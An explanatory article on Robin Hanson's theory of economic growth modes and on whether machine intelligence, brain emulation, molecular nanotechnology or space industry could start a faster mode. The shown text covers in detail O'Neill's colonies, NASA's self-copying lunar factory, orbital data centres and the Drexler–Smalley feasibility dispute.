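# Which technology could start the next growth mode: machine intelligence, brain emulation, nanotechnology or space industry

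## Growth modes and the four technologies proposed to start the next one

A growth mode is a long period in which the world's total output doubles at a roughly constant interval. Some economists divide human history into three such periods, foraging, farming and industry, each with growth more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Writers on the subject have proposed four technologies that might start a fourth, still faster mode: artificial intelligence built from scratch, computer emulation of human brains, manufacturing by molecular machines, and industry in space.

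### Three modes in two million years

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the numerical version of this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he fitted curves to world output from two million BC to the present. He revised the paper more than once, and the fit described here is from the 3 May 2000 version. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with population; Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits Hanson as the first to study output over such a long period.

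The data call for some caution because nobody measured output before the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long inferred earlier output from population, reasoning that people lived close to subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest entries in De Long's series with newer estimates from genetics, which put the human population at about ten thousand two million years ago. The resulting series has 54 data points, which for most of the period are essentially population estimates.

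Hanson first tried adding up several exponential curves. That took four terms, one of them a mode with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret and that seemed to be there only to smooth the path into industry. He preferred a second approach, which lets an old mode and a new one blend at an adjustable speed. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new, total output is

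(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is a plain sum. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and when a is close to zero the two blend over a very long time. Three modes were then enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Doublings of world output credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
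| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row is the pace that industry approaches in Hanson's fit, and no one has yet observed it for the world as a whole. The world economy of the late twentieth century doubled about every 15 years. The fit blends each mode into the next, and it makes the change to farming sharp (a = 2.4) but the change to industry extremely slow (a = 0.094), so the old mode still held growth back in 2000. Even at the crossover in 2020, the two modes carry equal weight in the growth rate, giving a doubling time of about twelve and a half years.

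Hanson extrapolated from how much faster each mode grew than the one before it. He began with the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Foraging grew about 150 times as fast as that, farming about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next jump resembles one of these, the next doubling time is industry's 6.3 years divided by one of the three factors, which Hanson calculated as 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

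The precision of the two-week estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's simple sum of exponentials, which fits the data almost as well, gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. His own estimates have varied over about the same range. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message announcing an early version of the work, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time "measured in days", but adds that the historical pattern only "weakly" suggests it. In the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, he put it at a month or less. Two weeks is the best-known figure, but it is near the fast end of a range that runs up to a few years. Researchers also dispute whether history divides into separate modes or shows one continuous acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic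 growth* summarizes this debate, and commenters on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argue it at length.

Hanson's arithmetic uses only the past doubling times, so he would have reached the same two weeks whatever technology he had in mind. He suggested that a new mode might be unable to work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also mentioned two candidates in passing. These were computers that substitute for most human labour and mature nanotechnology, which he attributed to others and gave a single sentence.

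The historical pattern sets a high bar for any candidate, because an invention can be very important without changing the growth rate. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* lists fire, writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines and electricity among the innovations that did not individually raise the growth rate, but helped an existing mode continue. No single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003 either, as Hanson pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, although computers spread during those years.

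### From doubling times to growth rates

Doubling times and growth rates are two ways of stating the same thing. If output grows at a continuous rate g per year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g years.

"Continuous" means that growth compounds at every moment rather than once a year. This makes little difference at low rates but a large difference at high rates, where the last column of the table is easier to picture than the middle one.

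| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Output after one year, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 (4.6%) | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | about 4,100 |
| 2 weeks | 18 | about 67 million |

An economy that doubled every two weeks for a year would grow by more than the human economy has grown since two million BC. Growth at that pace would soon reach physical limits. Hanson made this point even about a much slower mode, in which the economy would double every two years and twenty doublings would take only forty years.

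### Level effects, growth effects and accumulable inputs

Economists distinguish a level effect, a one-time rise in output, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate of output. A new growth mode needs a growth effect. Suppose two workers each get a 3 percent raise every year. One gets a single 10 percent raise and then goes back to 3 percent, while the other starts getting 6 percent every year. The first worker earns more for about three years, but after twenty years the first earns about twice the original salary and the second earns more than three times the original.

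Many impressive technologies would deliver only the first kind. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, argued for example that if the cost of generating electricity fell almost to zero, the economy would gain only a little, at least in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its delivery. Production also needs land, raw materials, skilled labour, machines and regulatory approval. Whichever input improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck that limits the gain from improving the others.

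So it matters a great deal whether a technology can remove a bottleneck for good. One way to do that is to make a scarce input accumulable, which means the economy can make more of it as fast as it invests. Machine tools and office buildings are accumulable, but land mostly isn't, and labour hasn't been so far because a new person takes about two decades to raise and train. Machines have mostly made workers more productive without replacing them, so slow population growth still limits the rest of the economy.

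Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from September 1998, worked out what happens when that limit goes. Output in his simplest model depends on labour, computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for the rest. Let q be the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. While only people can supply labour, steady growth is

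g = (q + 0.25n + 0.02p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02).

Once machines can do human jobs at a competitive cost, investors build them as long as their wages repay the expense. Labour then behaves like computers, its exponent joins theirs, and population drops out of the formula:

g = (q + 0.27p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27).

Hanson assumed that technology grows 1 percent a year, population grows 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 0.35. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, a doubling time of 16 years. The second gives 45 percent a year, a doubling time of 18 months.

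The tenfold jump requires both that labour can be accumulated and that it gets cheaper as fast as computers do. With computer prices held constant, the same two formulas give growth of about 2.9 percent before the change and 4.3 percent after it, an increase of about half. The result is also sensitive to how technology improves, which Hanson's basic model takes as given. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 eliminated the steady growth rate, and output grew at an ever-rising pace.

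This model is in some tension with Hanson's other 1998 paper, the one with the electricity example, in which he thought it unlikely that a single new technology could quickly bring about very fast growth. Hal Finney asked how Hanson would reconcile the two when he forwarded the 2004 essay to a mailing list. The essay suggests that part of the answer is the importance of labour, which by Hanson's figure receives seventy percent of world income. But by the earlier paper's argument, a technology would have to raise returns on even the worst investment that anyone still thinks worth making, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Cheap machine workers come closer to meeting that condition than cheap electricity does, though how close depends on what else production needs.

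### The four candidates

De novo machine intelligence is AI that people design or train from scratch rather than copy from a particular brain. Today's language models belong to this group. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected that earlier machines would make all later ones, and he called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He was writing about intelligence and did not quantify output. Hanson's model does, and it requires less than Good's machine. It needs only AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, which is what most people now mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI),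 and robots for the physical jobs.

A brain emulation is a computer model of one scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson's early papers call the result an "upload"; the later term for an emulated person is "em". *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares the process to porting software to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the software. Emulation would require good models of synapses and cells and a complete map of how they connect, but no theory of intelligence. It matters for growth because copying ems would make it possible to accumulate skilled labour. A copy of a trained lawyer would need no childhood or law school, so the number of ems could rise as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, provided someone paid for it.

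Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by machines that place molecules where a design requires them, including machines that build copies of themselves. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler contrasted it with the "bulk technology" of everything from flint axes to silicon chips, which handles atoms by the trillion. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the book's best-known calculation, in which Drexler assumed a self-copying machine of one billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second. It finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Since every copy then makes copies, one machine becomes more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. A doubling time of 1,000 seconds is far shorter than one of two weeks, but the calculation describes a device floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, with its energy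 and raw materials already supplied, whereas an economy has to produce them.

Space industry means mining, energy production and manufacturing off Earth, on a scale that could add noticeably to world output. In *The Colonization of Space*, a magazine article for physicists, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) proposed large rotating habitats built from lunar and later asteroid material and powered by sunlight. He assumed that the workforce of one colony could build another in six years, so the number of colonies would double every six years, starting around 2014 on his earliest schedule. This is the slowest growth rate proposed for any of the four technologies, and it is close to the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson later estimated for industry on Earth. Colonies doubling at this rate could keep up with the present growth mode once that mode reached full speed, but they would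 have to double more than a hundred times as fast to start a new mode of the kind Hanson projected.

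## The case for space industry

Later plans for space industry involve faster growth than O'Neill's first one. He soon cut the doubling time from six years to two, a NASA team designed a lunar factory with the same doubling time, and in a more recent plan, industry off Earth triples every year. All these plans rely on space having vastly more sunlight and raw material than Earth. If machines could build more machines from those resources, people on Earth would have to pay only for the first few.

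### Colonies that sell electricity

O'Neill sized his first colony to fit a budget. It would house 10,000 people, weigh 500,000 tons and cost about 31 billion dollars at 1972 prices, slightly less than the Apollo Moon landings. He planned to keep the cost down by taking 98 percent of the mass from the Moon. Moving a kilogram from there to the building site takes less than 5 percent of the energy needed to lift it from Earth. Because the Moon has no air, an electric launcher could also throw material into space without rockets. Two thousand people would build the colony in six years. Each would have to assemble about 42 tons per year, a rate O'Neill thought comparable to building large bridges.

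The colony also needed something to sell. In *Solar power from satellites*, the engineer Peter Glaser described a power station 22,300 miles above Earth that would collect sunlight and send the energy down as microwaves. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, O'Neill (1975) told a committee of the US Congress that colonists could build such stations from lunar material for far less than it would cost to launch them from the ground. Under his new schedule, each colony would build a copy of itself in two years. The schedule doubled the building crew to 4,000 and assumed that experience would make each worker one and a half times as productive. The colony's other 6,000 workers would build two power stations a year. He estimated that the programme's benefits would be 2.7 times its costs at 10 percent interest and roughly equal to them at 13 percent.

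In this plan the colonies stop multiplying after the sixteenth, only four doublings from the first, because by then they would have saturated the market for electricity. The colonists could keep building homes for new settlers, but they would run out of settlers. Starting with 10,000 residents and doubling every two years, the colonies would have room for everyone alive in 1974 after about 37 years. After that they could fill new colonies only as fast as the human population grew, and in 1974 it was doubling every 35 years. O'Neill's plan would accumulate land and energy but leave labour as scarce as before. A later version of his plan relies more on robots, which would also copy some of their own heavier and simpler components.

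### A factory that copies itself

A factory without residents would avoid the shortage of people. A NASA summer study designed one for the Moon in 1980, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982). Rockets would land a "seed" of 100 tons, about as much as four Apollo missions could have delivered. Robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, dig more soil from a pit around the edge, and feed it to chemical plants that extract metals and other materials. Under a roof of solar cells, other machines would shape these into parts and assemble them. The complete seed would be a disc 120 metres across and draw about 1.7 megawatts. It could make 100 tons of its own components in one working year. The design did not strictly need full automation because, as Freitas and Merkle recount, people could also run the factory remotely from Earth, or live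 in it and help it copy itself.

The team picked both main figures, 100 tons and one year, as trial values. Its estimates for the separate subsystems then added up to between 63 and 146 tons, a range consistent with the trial value but too wide to confirm it precisely. The year is a working year, and the team's growth table allows two calendar years for each one, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night.

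| Calendar years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if all of them work on the next copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 36 | 131,072 | about 37 million |

At 100 tons a year each, 37 million factories would produce almost 4 billion tons a year, which the team equated with the industrial output of all humanity. This is the most striking number in the study, and it depends on the right-hand column. If N factories share the work, a new one takes about 1/N of a working year, so the time needed to reach N factories is

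1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58 working years.

The number of factories then doubles every 0.69 working years, or about 17 calendar months, compared with two years for factories that work alone. But the formula assumes that building speed always rises in proportion to the number of builders, so a million factories would have to build the next one in about half a minute. The middle column is more believable, and it gives 13 million tons a year after 36 years.

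Both columns also assume that the factory can make all of its own parts, a property the team called closure. Earlier studies had estimated 90 to 96 percent closure for space factories that did not copy themselves. The missing "vitamin parts" included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. In a space-factory study hosted by the National Space Society, about 90 percent of each power satellite similarly comes from the Moon, and Earth supplies whatever the Moon lacks or is too difficult to make in a space factory.

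The last few percent of the factory's materials would require by far the most soil. The NASA team calculated that the factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and almost three tons for one that used the 84 elements in an estimate based on US industry. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore report that it may be more economical to import the last 5 to 10 percent.

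Importing the parts a space factory can't produce makes sense for a single large base, but it would prevent a new growth mode. If a factory makes a share c of its own mass (its closure), each imported ton supports 1/(1 − c) tons of factory. That is 20 tons at 95 percent closure and 100 tons at 99 percent. These large multiples increase the factory's size, but once it reaches that size, it can grow only as fast as shipments from Earth grow. Even in the slower column, a factory with 95 percent closure would need about 650,000 tons of imported parts a year after 36 years. To keep growing faster than shipments, the factory must make its own chips.

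### Starting with twelve tons

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center looked for a cheaper way to reach full closure. They realized that the first machines on the Moon only have to build a second generation, not copy themselves. The second generation can be worse than the first, as long as later generations improve.

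The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tons. It includes small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate by remote control. The second generation uses crude alloys from lunar soil and weighs two and a half times as much to do the same work. In later generations the materials improve and the robots need less supervision. The lunar industry makes 90 percent of its electronics in the third generation, 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. By the fifth generation it also has lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips.

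The whole process takes about 20 years. If the machines work at full speed, Earth has to land 41 tons of equipment in total, and the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tons of machinery and 100,000 robots. At half speed, Earth lands 12 tons, and the Moon ends up with 156 tons of machinery and 60 robots. Metzger and colleagues extrapolate that if the larger industry then tripled its energy use every year, it would use more energy than the United States in 11 years and a million times as much about 12 years later. Tripling every year means doubling in less than eight months, which is about 24 times as fast as the late twentieth-century world economy but well short of the factors of 140 to 250 in Hanson's series.

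These results come from a spreadsheet that balances mass and energy, and they depend heavily on how fast the machines can make parts relative to their own weight. In the main scenarios, each printer produces half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a single generation could take as long as ten years, while equipment broke down and the wages of operators on Earth added up. The authors expected that printing moulds and casting the parts in metal would solve this. They gave less support for making chips, expecting that after another couple of decades of improvement in dexterity, vision and independence, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The yearly tripling is also an assumption about what happens after the modelled period. The cost estimate covers only launch, not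 developing the machines or paying people to operate them remotely.

### Faster growth or more room

If robots learn to run mines, refineries and chip plants in space without people, they could do the same on Earth, which has air, water, concentrated ores and a huge network of suppliers, and where the first machines would not have to arrive by rocket. Most of the gain in growth would then come from automation rather than from the factories' location. Space could raise the growth rate further only if automated factories could copy themselves faster there than on Earth.

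The clearest reason they might is that space has more sunlight. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1.37 kilowatts per square metre, and in a high orbit it is available almost all the time. A good desert site averages about 0.3 kilowatts after allowing for night and weather. The same solar panel collects more than four times as much energy in space, so it recovers the energy used to make it in less than a quarter of the time. The Moon's surface has only part of this advantage because its nights are long. Metzger and colleagues assume that machines can run 70 percent of the time on the best polar sites and 40 percent closer to the equator, and in their model this difference cuts the industry's growth by more than a factor of ten. But more sunlight would speed up the whole economy only if energy were the main limit on production, and Hanson objects that energy and land are both small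 costs.

Space makes a much bigger difference to how long growth can continue. People use about 20 terawatts of power, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Jones, in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, gives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight that strikes Earth and 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's whole output. The number of doublings needed to reach each ceiling is

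log₂(1.74 × 10¹⁷ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 13 for the sunlight that strikes Earth, and

log₂(3.85 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44 for the whole Sun.

How long that takes depends on the doubling time.

| Energy use doubles every | Time to reach all the sunlight striking Earth | Time to reach the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | about 200 years | about 660 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 13 months | 3.7 years |
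| 2 weeks | 6 months | 1.7 years |

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites similar results, 400 years for Earth and 1,350 for the Sun, if energy use grows 2.3 percent a year (doubling about every 30 years). All these estimates assume that energy use rises in step with output. If the economy produces more with each unit of energy over time, output can keep growing for longer.

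Leaving Earth therefore adds about 31 doublings, more than the total for foraging, farming and industry in Hanson's fit. An economy that doubles every 15 years would not need any of these extra doublings for two centuries, but one that doubled every two weeks would need them within six months. A mode that fast would therefore need space industry almost immediately to continue, whatever technology started it. The extra production would also have to stay in space because, as Jones points out, beaming more and more power down to Earth would heat the planet.

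Jones goes further and argues that expansion into the galaxy would let exponential growth continue. It could not continue for long, because no one can travel faster than light. Suppose that settlers spread out in every direction at speed v. After t years they have reached everything inside a sphere of radius vt, which has a volume of

(4/3)π(vt)³.

If resources are spread evenly through space and settlement expands at a constant speed, the total within reach grows as the cube of time. Its annual growth rate after t years is 3/t, or 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Faster ships would make the settled sphere larger at every date but would not change this rate. An economy growing at any constant positive rate would therefore eventually catch up with the resources within reach. Between year 100 and year 1,000, the sphere would grow a thousandfold, or about ten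 doublings, while an economy that doubled every 15 years would double sixty times. Once the economy caught up, output could grow faster than the sphere only if people kept getting more value from each ton and joule.

If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, it would match the output of all the Milky Way's stars within 2,500 years, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. But the galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light could not reach most of those stars in that time.

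### Space industry in 2026

O'Neill's first budget relied on NASA's forecasts of Space Shuttle launch costs, which were too low by more than a factor of ten. When Metzger and colleagues made their estimates, a launch to low orbit typically cost about 10,000 dollars per kilogram, and landing one kilogram on the Moon meant lifting about four to orbit. At that price, launching enough to land NASA's 100-ton seed would have cost 4 billion dollars, and a 12-ton start about half a billion. The rocket company SpaceX was then advertising 1,500 to 2,400 dollars per kilogram for a new rocket, which would cut the launch cost of the 12-ton start to about 100 million dollars. SpaceX's rockets have since brought prices down to roughly the advertised level, although landing on the Moon costs extra. The main obstacle to delivering a seed factory is now that no one has built one, rather than the cost of launch.

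Production off Earth remains tiny. NASA tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on a Hawaiian volcano in 2008 and 2010. Its MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, and in 2024 the company Varda brought drug crystals back from orbit. These demonstrations are useful, but none of them made machine parts from local material, which every plan for self-copying industry requires.

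O'Neill's product, solar power from orbit, has also lost much of its appeal. When he testified, tests had achieved 54 percent efficiency in transmitting power by microwave. At that rate, a panel in orbit delivers only a little more than twice as much electricity as one in a desert, and the extra electricity has to pay for the launch, the transmitter and the receiving station. Solar power on the ground became about five times cheaper in the 2010s alone. Jones judged that power from space was many thousands of times more expensive than solar power on Earth, and expected it always to cost significantly more.

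Computing may be a better product, because a data centre in orbit can use its electricity on the spot and send down only data. Google has launched the first hardware for its own version of this idea, Project Suncatcher, and announced the launch on 1 October (Beals 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite is about the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It carries four of Google's AI chips. Its purpose is to test how they cope with the launch and with the radiation and temperatures of space (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

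SpaceX's Starmind project is far larger but still only a plan. The US government gave SpaceX permission on 25 November to launch up to 1 million data-center satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. The chip maker Nvidia announced a computing platform for them on 1 December, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

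In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects SpaceX to build a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal would take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the company's largest rocket, which has reached orbit twice. The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the full fleet, because it required no financial bond and its first deadline is in 2033. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that petitioned the regulator in the case, but that does not change the launch figures, which are a serious problem for the plan.

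Even at full scale, Starmind would not be the kind of industry that O'Neill or the NASA team had in mind. Canales tests the plan against a target of 100 gigawatts a year, which is half a percent of the power people use now. Factories on Earth would build every satellite, so the fleet could double only as fast as those factories and the rockets allowed. Starmind could still help space industry indirectly if customers pay for the computing. O'Neill expected income from early space business to help pay for better launch vehicles, and data centres might provide that income sooner than power stations would.

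## The case for molecular nanotechnology

The lunar factory that NASA's team designed would take a working year to make its own weight in parts. The machine in Drexler's 1986 calculation would take 17 minutes, mostly because it is much smaller. If molecular machines could work that fast, building more of them would take hardly any time, and they could make a wide range of other products.

### How an assembler would work

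The assembler in *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, is a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, a long molecule whose bumps work like the holes in punched paper tape. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. The arm takes a molecular tool loaded with a few atoms, moves it to the position the tape specifies and presses it against the unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds the atoms in place. The arm then swaps the empty tool for another and repeats the process.

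Small arms are fast because they have less far to go. If the tip of an arm moves at speed v and each stroke covers a distance L, a stroke takes a time of

L / v.

An arm a tenth as long, moving at the same speed, makes ten times as many strokes a second. Each stroke moves a smaller part, but the machine is smaller in the same proportion, so it handles its own weight in material in a tenth of the time. The arm Drexler proposed is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. He assumed it would make a million movements a second, which is equivalent, at that scale, to a person moving an arm about once a minute. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second.

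A machine that copies itself needs several such arms, at about a million atoms each, as well as tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. Drexler estimated the total at less than 150 million atoms, then raised it to a billion to allow for error. At a million atoms a second, copying the machine would take 1,000 seconds, the time he used in his calculation. Ten hours would allow 36 doublings, turning one machine into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

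If they consist mostly of carbon, those 69 billion machines weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total. After 66 doublings, a little over 18 hours from the start, the machines weigh more than a ton.

By then they also need another ton of the right chemicals every 17 minutes. In a later version of the design, which Freitas and Merkle also reproduce, the machines sit in "a special chemical bath" that supplies fuel and raw material. If ordinary chemical plants make this bath, the machines can multiply only as fast as the chemical industry grows, just as a lunar factory that imports its microchips can grow only as fast as the shipments do.

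Heat is another problem. Suppose each atom placed releases one electronvolt of waste heat, about a fifth of the energy of a strong carbon bond. A ton of machines copying themselves every 1,000 seconds would give off 8 megawatts, enough to bring a ton of water to a boil in under a minute.

Drexler did include instructions, in the form of the tape, and each machine copies its tape along with everything else. But someone first has to design a machine of a billion atoms and write the tape. The arm also has to follow it almost perfectly. If each atom takes one operation and an operation fails with probability r, the chance that a copy of N atoms has no errors is

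(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN).

Drexler's simplest later design, from 1992, has about 20 million atoms and, according to Freitas and Merkle, tolerates one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, 82 percent of copies would be perfect. A billion-atom machine with the same error rate would make a perfect copy less than once in 20,000 attempts. It could survive some errors, and Drexler expected mature systems to make only one in 10¹⁵ operations.

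### From floating machines to fixed factories

A single assembler would need more than a billion years to build one gram of product, even at a million atoms a second, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Making a useful quantity therefore requires an enormous number of assemblers working together. Drexler imagined them floating in a liquid in 1986, but in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, he put them in a factory small enough to fit on a desk.

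Freitas and Merkle describe how it would work. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks out the right ones and turns them the right way round. Mills, which repeat one fixed operation on whatever passes along a conveyor, join them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms assemble the blocks into larger blocks, larger arms assemble those, and so on through ten stages, each slower than the one before. Drexler compared it to building a car from a thousand pieces, each made from a thousand smaller pieces. Ten such levels are enough to build a car from molecules, because a thousand to the tenth power is 10³⁰, more than the number of atoms in a car.

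The factory weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product in an hour. If it can make all its own components, it can copy itself in about an hour, though none of the devices inside could do this alone. Drexler emphasized in a 2003 letter that his factories contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". This largely answered the fear of "grey goo", in which runaway replicators consume everything around them, and barely weakened the growth argument. An hour is much longer than 1,000 seconds, but the factory could run at 0.3 percent of its claimed speed and still double within the two weeks Hanson projected for the next growth mode.

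At full speed, one factory would become 17,000 tons of factories in a day, and after three and a half days they would outweigh the Earth. Supplies of material and energy would limit growth long before that. Slower factories have a different problem, which Freitas and Merkle raise about large self-copying machines such as the lunar one. An investor would have to pay skilled people to operate the seed remotely for 2 to 20 years before it made anything to sell, and would then own a factory that might already be obsolete. By contrast, with a copying time of 1,000 seconds, capacity could grow a millionfold in less than six hours.

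### Making goods as computers copy files

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and former president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, argues that physical production could follow the same economic path as information technology. A computer can copy a finished program for almost nothing, and a nanofactory would come close to doing the same with objects. It could make a pump or a solar panel from the same feedstock by following different instructions. Freitas and Merkle project an eventual manufacturing cost of $1 to $1,000 per kilogram. Raw materials, at 10 to 50 cents per kilogram, would become the largest part of the basic cost of production. These figures exclude development, distribution and legal costs.

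Hanson's 1998 growth model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that nanotechnology made all capital, such as buildings and vehicles, get cheaper as fast as computers do, but that only people could supply labour. The falling prices would then count with a weight of 0.52 instead of 0.02, and the growth rate would become

g = (q + 0.25n + 0.52p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02).

With Hanson's values for q, n and p, this gives growth of 41 percent a year, a doubling time of 20 months. That is almost as fast as the 45 percent he calculated for machines that do human jobs, so nanotechnology could in principle speed up growth a great deal without replacing any workers. With both changes at once, growth would reach about 120 percent a year and output would double in seven months.

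But p has to stay at 0.35, so prices must keep halving every two years. If the cost of a machine falls from 100 dollars per kilogram to 50 cents, that is fewer than eight halvings, which take about 15 years. The cost then reaches the price of the raw materials, and growth in the model drops back to about 4 percent. The economy would be much richer, but this would be a one-time gain. Computers avoided the problem because engineers kept fitting more computing power into each kilogram. Motors and batteries might improve in a similar way for a while, but it is hard to see how a house or a road could become twice as useful every two years. Critics also object that manufacturing is less than 10 percent of US output.

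### The dispute over feasibility

*Nanosystems* has divided its readers. In his blog post *If biology is so smart*, the physicist Richard Jones jokingly compared it to *The Lord of the Rings*, which half the world thinks is the best book ever written and the other half thinks is rubbish. Hanson is one of the book's admirers. He wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler* that "little in there is likely to be very wrong", although he criticized Drexler's later writing for going well beyond physical science.

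The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum 2003) introduces four letters between the two men. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed any fingers. An assembler would press one reactive molecule against another, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would hold each atom in place.

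Drexler was right about his technical work, but his popular book helps explain the misunderstanding. A later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), promises a technology that "will handle individual atoms and molecules with control and precision".

Smalley then raised a better objection. Drexler had compared his assemblers to enzymes, and Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry. But he said that they work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. Without water, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that his machines would add control over where each reaction happens. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, so most unwanted reactions would never start. Smalley conceded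 that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Neither man could settle by argument how long that list was. Drexler claimed that suitable reactions would run at millions of steps per second, as reliably as the switches in a computer, but he based this claim on theoretical analysis.

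A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in 2006, when it reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme. It accepted that theorists could calculate how such factories might perform, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions they would manage, or their speed, error rates and energy efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

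Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, accepts that living cells prove complex assembly by molecular machines is possible. Cells contain molecular motors, channels that sort molecules, and ribosomes, which build proteins from instructions in RNA. But these machines do not resemble Drexler's rigid cogs and gears. Freitas and Merkle summarize the general objection as being that things at this scale are "too wiggly, squishy, and sticky" for ordinary machinery. Heat keeps every molecule shaking, and surfaces cling to each other. Cells use both effects when their proteins fold and find their partners by drifting in water. Rigid parts would have to resist these effects, and they might not even keep their shape. According to a passage in the LessWrong discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, the outermost layer or two of atoms in a very small ball of diamond spontaneously rearrange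 themselves.

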